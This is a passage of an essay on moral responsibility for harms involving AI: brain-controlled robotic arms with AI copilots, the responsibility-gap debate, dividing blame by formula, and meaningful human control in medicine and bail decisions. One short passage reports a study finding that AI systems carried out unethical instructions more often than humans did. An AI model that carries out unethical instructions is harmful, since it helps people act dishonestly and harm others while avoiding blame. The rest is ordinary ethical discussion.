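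Later studies claim earlier detection. In *Detection of Driver Braking Intention Using EEG Signals During Simulated Driving*, Nguyen and Chung (2019) report detecting the intention to brake about 600 milliseconds before the driver braked, with 91 percent accuracy. If their drivers responded about as fast as those in the other simulator, the detection came less than 200 milliseconds after the hazard appeared. The signal at that point may mostly show that the driver has seen something. Blankertz and colleagues found that the brain activity before emergency braking begins with a response to the flash of the brake lights, and that preparation for the movement appears later.

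Accuracy of 91 percent would also be poor for a car that acts on the signal alone. If the program misread 9 percent of ordinary moments as emergencies and checked once a second, the car would brake hard about every 11 seconds. Engineers could require a stronger signal before the car brakes, but the program would then detect some real emergencies later or miss them.

Acting on an early signal also leaves the driver less time to change her mind. Blankertz and colleagues describe an experiment in which ten people tried to press a floor button before a light turned red. A computer monitored their brain activity and turned the light red when it detected that they were preparing to move. They could still cancel the movement until about 200 milliseconds before it began. The researchers concluded that no critical action should depend on such early signals, since a driver who is preparing to brake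 may realise that steering is safer. The same caution applies to Li and colleagues' hope that a robotic arm could act on an intention before the user starts to move.

Even a perfect detector of the intention to brake would not do what Mann wants. A driver intends to brake whether she sees a child or a cardboard box in the road, and the signal does not show what she would sacrifice to avoid a collision. An interface that carried more information might let her choose between left and right, but she would still need time to find out who was on each side.

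Installing such a link anyway could harm the driver. The car might record a flinch as her brain's "choice" to go left. A company could then use that recording as evidence against her and draw attention away from the speed it had set for the street, which would make her a moral crumple zone.

### Feeling in control

People usually know which movements are their own. Psychologists call this the sense of agency, and shared control can make it unreliable. In *Did I do that?*, Haselager (2012) considers a brain-controlled wheelchair whose software senses its surroundings, avoids obstacles and finds a path. If the software takes over without signalling it, the user may not know whether she or the chair made a particular turn.

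People can also feel responsible for something they did not do. *Tracking the Sense of Agency in BCI Applications* (van Acken, 2012) describes an experiment in which participants believed they were controlling a virtual hand by imagining movements. The hand actually followed a fixed program, so any sense of agency they reported was an illusion.

People's sense of agency may depend more on what they see than on what their brain signals did, as the title of *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* indicates. The type of signal also matters. In *Agency and responsibility over virtual movements controlled through different paradigms of brain–computer* (2019), healthy volunteers controlled a virtual arm either by imagining a movement or through the brain's response to a visual stimulus. Both methods gave them a sense of agency, but imagining the movement gave a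 stronger one.

A copilot that turns a poor signal into a smooth reach may therefore leave the user feeling that she did it all herself. That feeling is pleasant and arguably the purpose of the device, but it makes her testimony weak evidence after an accident. If Ruth says "I must have done that", an investigator should still check what the software contributed.

Many users want real control as well as the feeling of it. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites evidence that a highly autonomous system can outperform direct brain control, but that users preferred more control. A designer who maximised speed and accuracy would override that preference.

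### Who is responsible for the spilled tea

Suppose the robotic hand grips the mug, tips it and scalds Ruth's carer. It would be a mistake to divide responsibility in proportion to $\alpha$, which would assign 99.9 percent to the AI or its makers. If Ruth had wanted to scald the carer and had deliberately steered to the tea, she would be fully to blame, even though the AI guided the last few centimetres. If she had been steering away throughout, she would not be to blame at all, though $\alpha$ would be the same.

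Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues (2018) note that actions through a BCI seem to differ from ordinary ones because a computer executes them and a machine brings about their effects. Stephen Rainey, Hannah Maslen and Julian Savulescu argue in *When Thinking Is Doing* (2020) that people should mostly treat these as ordinary actions. They want the law to widen its definition of action, which traditionally requires a willed bodily movement. Otherwise someone could do serious harm through a BCI and claim not to have acted. But they recognise that users may be less able to control their brain states than their limbs, and less able to foresee the consequences.

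This seems the right starting point for Ruth. If she saw the hand approaching the tea at 20 cm and let it continue because she was willing to have tea, she had most of the control and deserves some blame for not taking more care. If she noticed at 10 cm and tried to stop it, she had almost no control. She may also have triggered the grip unintentionally, because the command to close the hand comes through the same noisy signal.

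The engineers decided how soon the AI would take over, and whether it would handle hot tea the same way as a wooden block. They could have made the arm pause before it touched anything dangerous. They and the clinic that fitted the arm owe the carer an explanation, and the manufacturer might have to pay compensation if a court found the design defective. Ruth might owe an explanation too, but only of what she was trying to do.

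### When the device affects the user's judgement

Ruth can at least see the hand going to the wrong cup, but some devices could affect her ability to notice or care about a mistake. Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses through electrodes implanted in the brain, most often to relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Adaptive stimulation varies the current in response to brain signals, within limits that a clinician sets. US regulators approved an adaptive system made by Medtronic in 2025.

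Stimulation can alter mood or make people impulsive. In 2004 the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a patient with severe Parkinson's disease who became manic under the older, constant form of stimulation. He could move with the device on but was not competent to decide about his treatment, while turning it off left him competent but severely disabled. His doctors asked him to choose while the device was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

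The doctors respected his judgement, but their procedure would be harder to apply to an adaptive device. If the current changes throughout the day, a patient may approve of a setting partly because of its effect on him, and there may be no single "on" state for him to judge. Switching the device off does not guarantee a neutral judgement, because severe symptoms and fear can also distort a choice. A clinician could ask relatives whether the patient has changed, or agree with him beforehand on which changes would justify lowering the current. But relatives may prefer a calmer patient to a happier one, and people sometimes have good reasons to abandon an earlier agreement.

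### Logs, vetoes and limits on the AI's share

Manufacturers could log the user's decoded command, the AI's guess, its share of control and the final movement. In Downey and colleagues' system, this would mean 33 or 50 entries a second. A log would show that Ruth's decoded command was "left" when the hand moved right. But an investigator could not tell from the log whether she intended that command or the software had decoded it from noise. The investigator also could not find out what Ruth would have done alone just by rerunning the log without the AI, because she was reacting to movements that the AI had influenced. The log would also contain recordings of her brain activity, which she might not want an insurer to see.

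A veto would let the user stop the arm. If she has to give it through the BCI, it will be as unreliable as her other commands, and the system could mistake a burst of noise for a veto and make the arm drop a glass. A separate channel, such as speech or a switch, would be better for those who can use one, but people with the most severe paralysis may have no such channel. Nor can any user veto a movement that is over before she notices it.

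Designers could instead limit the AI's share of control. If it never exceeded 60 percent, Ruth's command and the AI's would cancel out in the example, and the hand would stop drifting towards the tea. But the limit would also pass at least 40 percent of the noise in her signal to the hand just when it needed to be steady. Downey and colleagues' second participant could not complete the block task without help. A strict limit might protect his authority over the arm but leave him unable to pick anything up with it.

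Users could choose their own limits on assistance, with more help for water and less for hot drinks. Downey and colleagues suggest letting users switch the assistance on and off. This lets the person who lives with the arm make part of the value choice, although a new user can hardly know how often it will go wrong. The user's carer, who could be scalded, also has a reasonable claim to a say in the setting for hot drinks.

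## Whether responsibility disappears when a machine decides

Ruth's carer can ask the engineers why the robotic arm took over when it did, because they chose the numbers that determined the timing. Other AI systems learn their behaviour from data, and their makers may not be able to predict what they will do in a given case. Some philosophers conclude that when such a system harms someone, there may be nobody to blame.

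### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the ordinary rule that the operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as its manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The operator has control because she knows from the manual what to expect. But no manual can specify how a machine will behave if it keeps learning while people use it. In one of his examples, an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had been changing its own settings.

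Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally count as a war crime. The designers built it to make its own choices, and the commanding officer could not control which choices it made. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes Sparrow's objection that blaming the officer can mean holding someone "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control." Punishing the machine is also impossible, so Sparrow found no one to hold responsible.

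Both versions share the same structure:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. When a learning machine causes harm, its makers and users sometimes lack that control or foresight.
3. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
4. There are no other candidates.
5. So for some of the harms that learning machines cause, nobody deserves blame.

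There is a responsibility gap only if the harm calls for blame. Matthias accepts that nobody is to blame for some ordinary accidents. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, society bears the loss. An executive arriving late seems closer to that case than to a war crime.

In 2016 the legal philosopher John Danaher described a related "retribution gap". Many people want someone to suffer for a serious wrong, and he expected them to still want this when a robot does the harm and no person deserves the punishment. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley uses the name "no appropriate subject of punishment" for the objection that military robots leave no one to punish. Danaher feared that people would look for a scapegoat. If they do, the retribution gap helps explain moral crumple zones, since the nearest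 human is the easiest to punish.

### Control before the harm

Much of the argument depends on premise 2, that makers and users lack control and foresight. A drunk driver may have little control when he crashes, but he deserves blame because he had control when he decided to drink and drive. Similarly, a company may be unable to prevent a particular mistake by its machine, but it may have decided whether to release the machine, where people could use it and what safeguards it had. Matthias partly accepts this. He says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly warning of the dangers. But he also thinks modern societies cannot do without learning machines, so a safe alternative may not have existed.

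Matthias is less convincing when he dismisses failure statistics because they do not guarantee that a particular machine will work. Makers often know how frequently a machine will fail, even if they cannot tell when, and people deserve blame for many harms that they could foresee only in general. A caterer who leaves chicken in the sun does not know which guest will fall ill, just as Tesla could not know which drivers would look away from the road.

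Matthias's own example of a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images shows how much a maker can foresee. The program was meant for places without an experienced pathologist, and its makers set it up to miss hardly any cancers, accepting more false alarms in return. Matthias concludes that the programmer cannot justly be blamed for a false alarm if people knew the program's limits beforehand. He is probably right, but this leaves little of a gap in responsibility, because the programmer made a value choice, can explain it and has a good defence of it. A patient who went through weeks of needless fear could ask the programmer for reasons, even if the programmer did nothing wrong.

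Premise 2 also fits some systems better than others. The Public Safety Assessment adds up fixed points for nine facts about a defendant, so a court can check exactly how it calculated the score. A neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read as a list of rules. Its makers can test it but cannot be sure they have found every fault. If it keeps learning after its release, those tests go out of date. A company that releases such a system deserves more blame for poor testing and monitoring, but less for a fault that careful testing would not have found.

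The philosopher Sven Nyholm denies premise 2 for a different reason. In a 2018 paper on collaboration between humans and robots, he accepts that an automated car or weapon can act in a limited sense, but argues that it does so in collaboration with people who are in charge. They set its goals, supervise it and can stop or change it, so they are responsible for what it does, roughly as a manager is responsible for delegated work. This is plausible for Uber, which could watch its test cars and rewrite their software. It is less plausible for Maya, who was allowed to read while the car drove, but the supervisor need not be inside the car, and the company that monitors and updates the fleet fits that role better.

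Collaboration can also go wrong when neither partner seems to make a bad decision. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* gives the example of a driver who thinks the car is about to stop for a pedestrian and so does nothing. If the software worked as intended and the driver's expectation was reasonable, the people who designed the car's signals probably had the best chance of preventing the crash.

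### Organisations and the problem of many hands

Christian List, a philosopher who works on group decisions, rejects premise 4, that there are no other candidates. He argues that an organisation can be responsible in its own right if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand what is at stake and controls what it does. He applied this view to AI in a 2021 paper.

An organisation may meet these conditions even when no employee does. Suppose one team at a carmaker knows that the software reacts late to children behind parked cars, and another knows that a new route passes a school. Neither team knows enough to foresee a crash, but the company has both facts and could have made the teams share them. Schulzke makes a similar reply to Sparrow in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, placing responsibility for autonomous weapons within the military chain of command.

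Holding a company responsible may not satisfy people who want retribution, because a company can't go to prison and its shareholders may end up paying the fine. Individual managers can also shift blame onto the company, though they are still responsible for their own part.

Finding the responsible person can still be difficult. *When Doctors and AI Interact* (Verdicchio and Perin, 2022) examines a program that looks for malformations in the corpus callosum, the band of tissue that joins the two halves of the brain. A diagnosis depends on the maker of the scanner, the company that supplied the image-cleaning software, the hospitals whose scans went into a reference atlas, the researchers who decided what to measure, the programmers and the clinician. If the program used a neural network, the diagnosis would also depend on the people who chose its settings and those who supplied its training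 data. A fault at any stage could cause a missed diagnosis.

When many people contribute to a harm, it is often hard to identify who is at fault. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, but it doesn't mean that no one is responsible. A real gap in responsibility is more likely when everyone makes a small, excusable error and the errors together hide the malformation. Even then, the hospital that assembled the system may be at fault for never testing it as a whole.

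### Dividing the causes by formula

A formula called the Shapley value can divide a harm among several contributors. It introduces their faults one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much harm each fault adds. For example, a flawed program alone would cause 4 extra missed tumours per 1,000 scans, and a hurried radiologist alone would cause 2. Together they cause 12, because each would otherwise have caught many of the other's mistakes. If the flaw comes first, it adds 4 and the hurry adds 8. If the hurry comes first, it adds 2 and the flaw adds 10. The averages are

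$$\text{program} = \frac{4+10}{2} = 7, \qquad \text{radiologist} = \frac{2+8}{2} = 5.$$

The radiologist's causal share is therefore 5 out of 12, or 42 percent. It would be the same whether she hurried to leave early, for which she would deserve blame, or because the hospital gave her 20 seconds per scan, which would be a good excuse. The formula also divides the harm only among the contributors someone chose to include. If the hospital's schedule caused the hurry, one could equally well assign the 42 percent to the hospital. A causal share does not measure blame, because it leaves out why people acted, what they knew and what else they could have done.

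Schölkopf and Jin also object that, under Shapley values, the party that does most of the work tends to get most of the blame. If a program reads 950 scans and makes five mistakes while a doctor reads 50 and makes two, the program has caused more mistakes, although its error rate is much lower.

They use a causal model instead, a set of equations for how each part of a decision depends on the others. To find out whether human review would have caught a missed tumour, they keep the details of the case fixed and recalculate the result as if people decided every case. If the program handled the scan alone, someone has to estimate the answer, because no person read the scan. If radiologists catch 70 percent of tumours that look like the missed one, human review would probably have caught this one.

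The causal model alone does not justify the rules for assigning responsibility, which also need a moral standard. Under these rules, the AI and the designer of the flagging rule are to blame for an unflagged scan even if flagging it would have changed nothing. The standard given is that a responsible system should always consider whether human help could reduce the risk, which is sensible for designers.

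Their matching rule is harder to defend. It blames the reviewer if the program did flag the scan. She may deserve blame if people miss such tumours through carelessness. But if the tumour was invisible to the human eye, she had no real control over the outcome, and the rule would make her a moral crumple zone.

### Whether a machine can deserve blame

Verdicchio and Perin defend premise 3, that the machine cannot deserve blame. They argue that a responsible agent must be able to recognise a decision as its own, which requires self-awareness that AI systems lack. Punishing a machine would also express nothing to society about wrongdoing, because nobody would regard the harm as truly the machine's own. People may suspend, reprogram or destroy a dangerous system, but only to prevent further harm.

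The philosopher Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility includes several practices, such as demanding reasons, criticising and imposing sanctions, and that people can extend some of them to machines. This challenges premise 3, at least for forms of responsibility other than deserved blame. If a chatbot renews the wrong prescriptions, for instance, its owners can examine how it reached each decision, correct it and restrict what it may do.

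Correction serves some of the purposes of blame, but the patient with the serious bleed may also want remorse from someone who understands what happened to him. A chatbot can apologize without feeling remorse. In *Responsibility, Habit, and Control*, Dodig-Crnkovic (2026) gives AI systems "functional" responsibility for the tasks people assign to them, but leaves moral responsibility with people and institutions. This distinction is useful to an investigator, especially when one AI system supervises another and it is unclear which failed, but it does not help her decide who deserves blame.

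Many people assign some responsibility to machines. Longin (2023) asked participants to rate responsibility in stories about people who relied on AI. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame* reports the results for a driver with either an AI assistant or a navigation instrument without AI. Participants held the AI assistant partly responsible for both successes and failures, even though they described it as a mere tool. These intuitions can't establish whether a machine deserves blame, but jurors who share them might be too lenient towards a driver or the company that built the assistant.

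### Whether a gap would be a bad thing

In 2022, Peter Königs asked why a responsibility gap should trouble anyone. If a harm is nobody's fault, blaming nobody is correct, just as it is after an earthquake. The victim may need money, but an insurer can pay without finding a culprit, as Sam's insurer would. Königs can accept the argument for a responsibility gap and still deny that the gap is a serious problem.

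In a paper published the same year, Danaher argued that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. Some choices are tragic, such as when a doctor has two dying patients and one ventilator. Every option sacrifices something important, and the person who chooses may feel guilty whatever she does. He argued that delegating some tragic choices to machines could spare people this burden, though he did not recommend it for every hard decision.

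In the ventilator case, someone still has to decide how the machine will choose. A committee could do this calmly in advance, without having to see the patient it turned away, and that may well be kinder to the doctor. But the committee would have made the ethical judgement and would owe the family an explanation, so delegation would move much of the responsibility to the committee without removing it.

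People may also use a responsibility gap to act dishonestly. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. People behaved less honestly when they delegated tasks to AI, and AI systems followed unethical instructions more often than humans did.

In another experiment, participants decided how much money to transfer to someone else and could involve an AI in the decision. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* reports that those who involved the AI transferred significantly less. Participants who thought the AI bore more responsibility were also more likely to involve it. Because participants chose whether to involve the AI, it may not have caused the smaller transfers. But the difference probably didn't arise just because selfish people preferred the AI, since more generous participants were more likely to use it.

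These results weaken the comparison with earthquakes, because nobody can arrange an earthquake to avoid blame for a decision, but a manager who wants to refuse difficult applicants can easily have a program do it.

### How restricted choices affect the sense of responsibility

People who feel less responsible may also supervise less carefully. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how an AI system that restricts a supervisor's options affects how responsible the supervisor feels. They analysed data from 274 people who monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each emergency, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen listed six actions. Depending on the participant's group, the AI left all six available or blocked all but four, two or one as unsafe. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.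 Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how responsible they, the system and its developer were for the crash.

Participants with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. The published test statistics imply that the number of actions accounted for a little over a third of the variation in participants' ratings of their own responsibility, after ranking those ratings from lowest to highest, but only about 3 percent of the variation in their ratings of the AI. Faas and colleagues write in their abstract that judgements of the AI did not change, but in their results they report a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly.

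Participants who felt less responsible therefore mostly don't seem to have held anyone else more responsible. This looks like a small responsibility gap in how people felt, though not necessarily in who was actually responsible. Nobody in any group could have prevented the last crash, yet participants with several actions felt more responsible for it. They may also have been thinking of earlier crashes, since they had chosen less accurately in the first nine emergencies than the group with one action. The participants were not trained operators, and no real drone was at risk.

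Restricting the choice improved accuracy only when it left a single action. People could still reject that action, but across all groups they rejected every available action in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, and doing so could not have saved the drone. An employer who wants the fewest crashes might therefore give the supervisor a single action, but should not then treat her as the decision-maker. Faas and colleagues question whether a human supervisor should be required when she has no meaningful choice and adds little to safety.

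Asking people how they feel may not capture their whole experience of control. Le (2026) describes a second measure, temporal binding, which is people's tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its result as closer together in time than they were. PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents new psychology research shows* describes an experiment that used both measures. Participants had to stop a circle from growing, either alone or with an artificial partner called Bobby. With Bobby, they reported less control but perceived a shorter gap between their action and its result, which usually indicates a stronger sense of control. An employer who wants to know whether supervisors still feel in charge should not rely on a single questionnaire.

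AI can also influence a supervisor's values while leaving every option open. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff gave participants advice on nine dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. Advice from an AI affected their choices about as much as advice from a human, and a second study found the same in 20 dilemmas, including everyday ones. In the first study, participants were more willing to follow advice to respect a moral rule than advice to save the greater number. Someone who takes such advice is still responsible for her choice, just as if a friend had advised her, but the company that trained the AI may have influenced thousands of other people in the same direction.

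### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two requirements for meaningful human control, intended to prevent gaps in responsibility through design. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. The second, tracing, requires someone involved in the system's design or use to understand it and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects. The "system" includes people and institutions as well as software.

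Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built on an account of control by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which also inspired Matthias. On that account, a person has control when she acts through a process that is her own and responds to reasons. Matthias looked for this control in the individual maker or operator, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven looked for it in the whole arrangement, so they did not require anyone to have a hand on the controls at the moment of harm.

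One can test whether a system tracks a reason by changing that reason and seeing whether the result changes. In the AI-led phase of Utah's prescription pilot, a patient on a blood thinner who has signs of bleeding should see a doctor. If the chatbot never asks about bleeding, it will renew the drug whether or not the patient is bleeding, so it fails to track the reason that matters most. Adding the question could fix this without requiring a doctor to review every renewal.

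Responsibility is hard to trace to the doctor named on the prescription if she has never seen the case and does not know how the software decides. It is easier to trace to the clinicians who wrote the software's questions, provided that they understand how the software uses the answers and accept responsibility for the prescription renewals that follow.

A bail hearing with a risk score is human-led. The score alone tracks very little, since it stays the same when the judge learns that the defendant looks after his grandmother. But the judge can act on that fact, so the court as a whole can still meet the tracking condition. If she follows the recommendation every time, the condition fails even though she keeps her full legal authority. Tracing is fairly easy with the PSA, because its points are public and the judge knows she must give reasons for her ruling. It was harder in Loomis's case,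 because the judge could not examine the formula behind the scores he cited.

Ruth's robotic arm is a fused system. When she steers away from the hot tea and the hand keeps moving towards it, the system is not tracking her reasons. A design that gives her more control whenever she and the AI disagree would track them better. Ruth cannot satisfy the tracing condition if she does not know when the AI takes over. The engineers can, but only if they have considered what their settings mean for someone holding a hot drink, and not just whether the settings work well with wooden blocks.

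An AI-led system can therefore meet both conditions, and human leadership does not guarantee that a system will. But the tracking condition does not specify whose reasons should count. Ruth may want the arm to move quickly, while her carer wants it to stop before it touches a mug. A system could respond perfectly to Ruth and still be unfair to the carer, so someone must first decide how to balance their interests.

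The effects of the two conditions also vary with the kind of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their part in a harm to those it affects, and in a public accountability gap, officials cannot explain a decision to the public. In an active responsibility gap, the people who build or use a system do not see preventing harm as their job. A law that makes an insurer pay after a crash does not by itself close any of these gaps. Tracing helps most with the active responsibility gap, because it requires someone to accept the job of preventing harm before anything goes wrong.

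### Whether medicine needs a doctor in every decision

Verdicchio and Perin want stricter human involvement in medicine. They consider four arguments against fully automating medicine and find two inconclusive. One is that AI cannot be reliable because it learns from imperfect human data, but some programs already seem to match or exceed trained professionals. The other is that medicine needs human creativity, but AI systems can also produce surprising and useful results.

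Verdicchio and Perin give more weight to the other two arguments. The first is about security, because an attacker could reverse a program's result by changing a few pixels in a scan, and a doctor would not see the change. The second, on which their case mostly depends, is about opacity. Patients have a right to refuse treatment, so they need an explanation before they consent. Nobody can properly explain a diagnosis if nobody can tell how the program reached it. Machines also cannot bear moral responsibility. Verdicchio and Perin conclude that AI may assist a doctor, but she must take an active and responsible part in every decision.

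The best objection is that ordinary medicine is opaque too. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work, and that good evidence of accuracy and effects matters more than an explanation. Aspirin, for example, was sold for about 70 years before scientists worked out how it relieves pain. If patients could validly agree to take it, they should be able to agree to the use of an opaque program whose error rate is well tested.

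Verdicchio and Perin reply that a doctor who prescribes a poorly understood drug still guides the patient through the options, whereas an opaque program takes over the reasoning itself and may hide value choices. Hidden value choices matter because a patient should know if a program misses more cancers so that it raises fewer false alarms. But its makers can disclose that trade-off without explaining how every pixel affected the result. If a woman knows how often a screening program misses cancers, how often it raises false alarms and why the clinic accepts those rates, that seems to be enough for her to reasonably consent to screening, though not to surgery based on the result.

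Another question is how much the doctor should check the program's work. Verdicchio and Perin propose a "principle of confidence", which they compare to driving. A driver may assume that others will obey the rules until she sees one who is clearly about to break them. Similarly, a doctor may trust a certified program until she sees concrete signs of error or someone uses it for a purpose its approval does not cover. They acknowledge the objection that she cannot notice those signs without checking the program's work. For opaque systems, they say she should diagnose the patient independently, even when nothing looks wrong.

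That would make the doctor's opinion worth more as a second opinion, but using AI would save much less time. It would also leave some patients worse off. Matthias's lung cancer program was for areas without an experienced pathologist, where requiring a specialist to check every result would leave patients with no diagnosis. A patient there might sensibly prefer an opaque diagnosis with a known error rate. The health service offering it would still have to explain why there is no pathologist.
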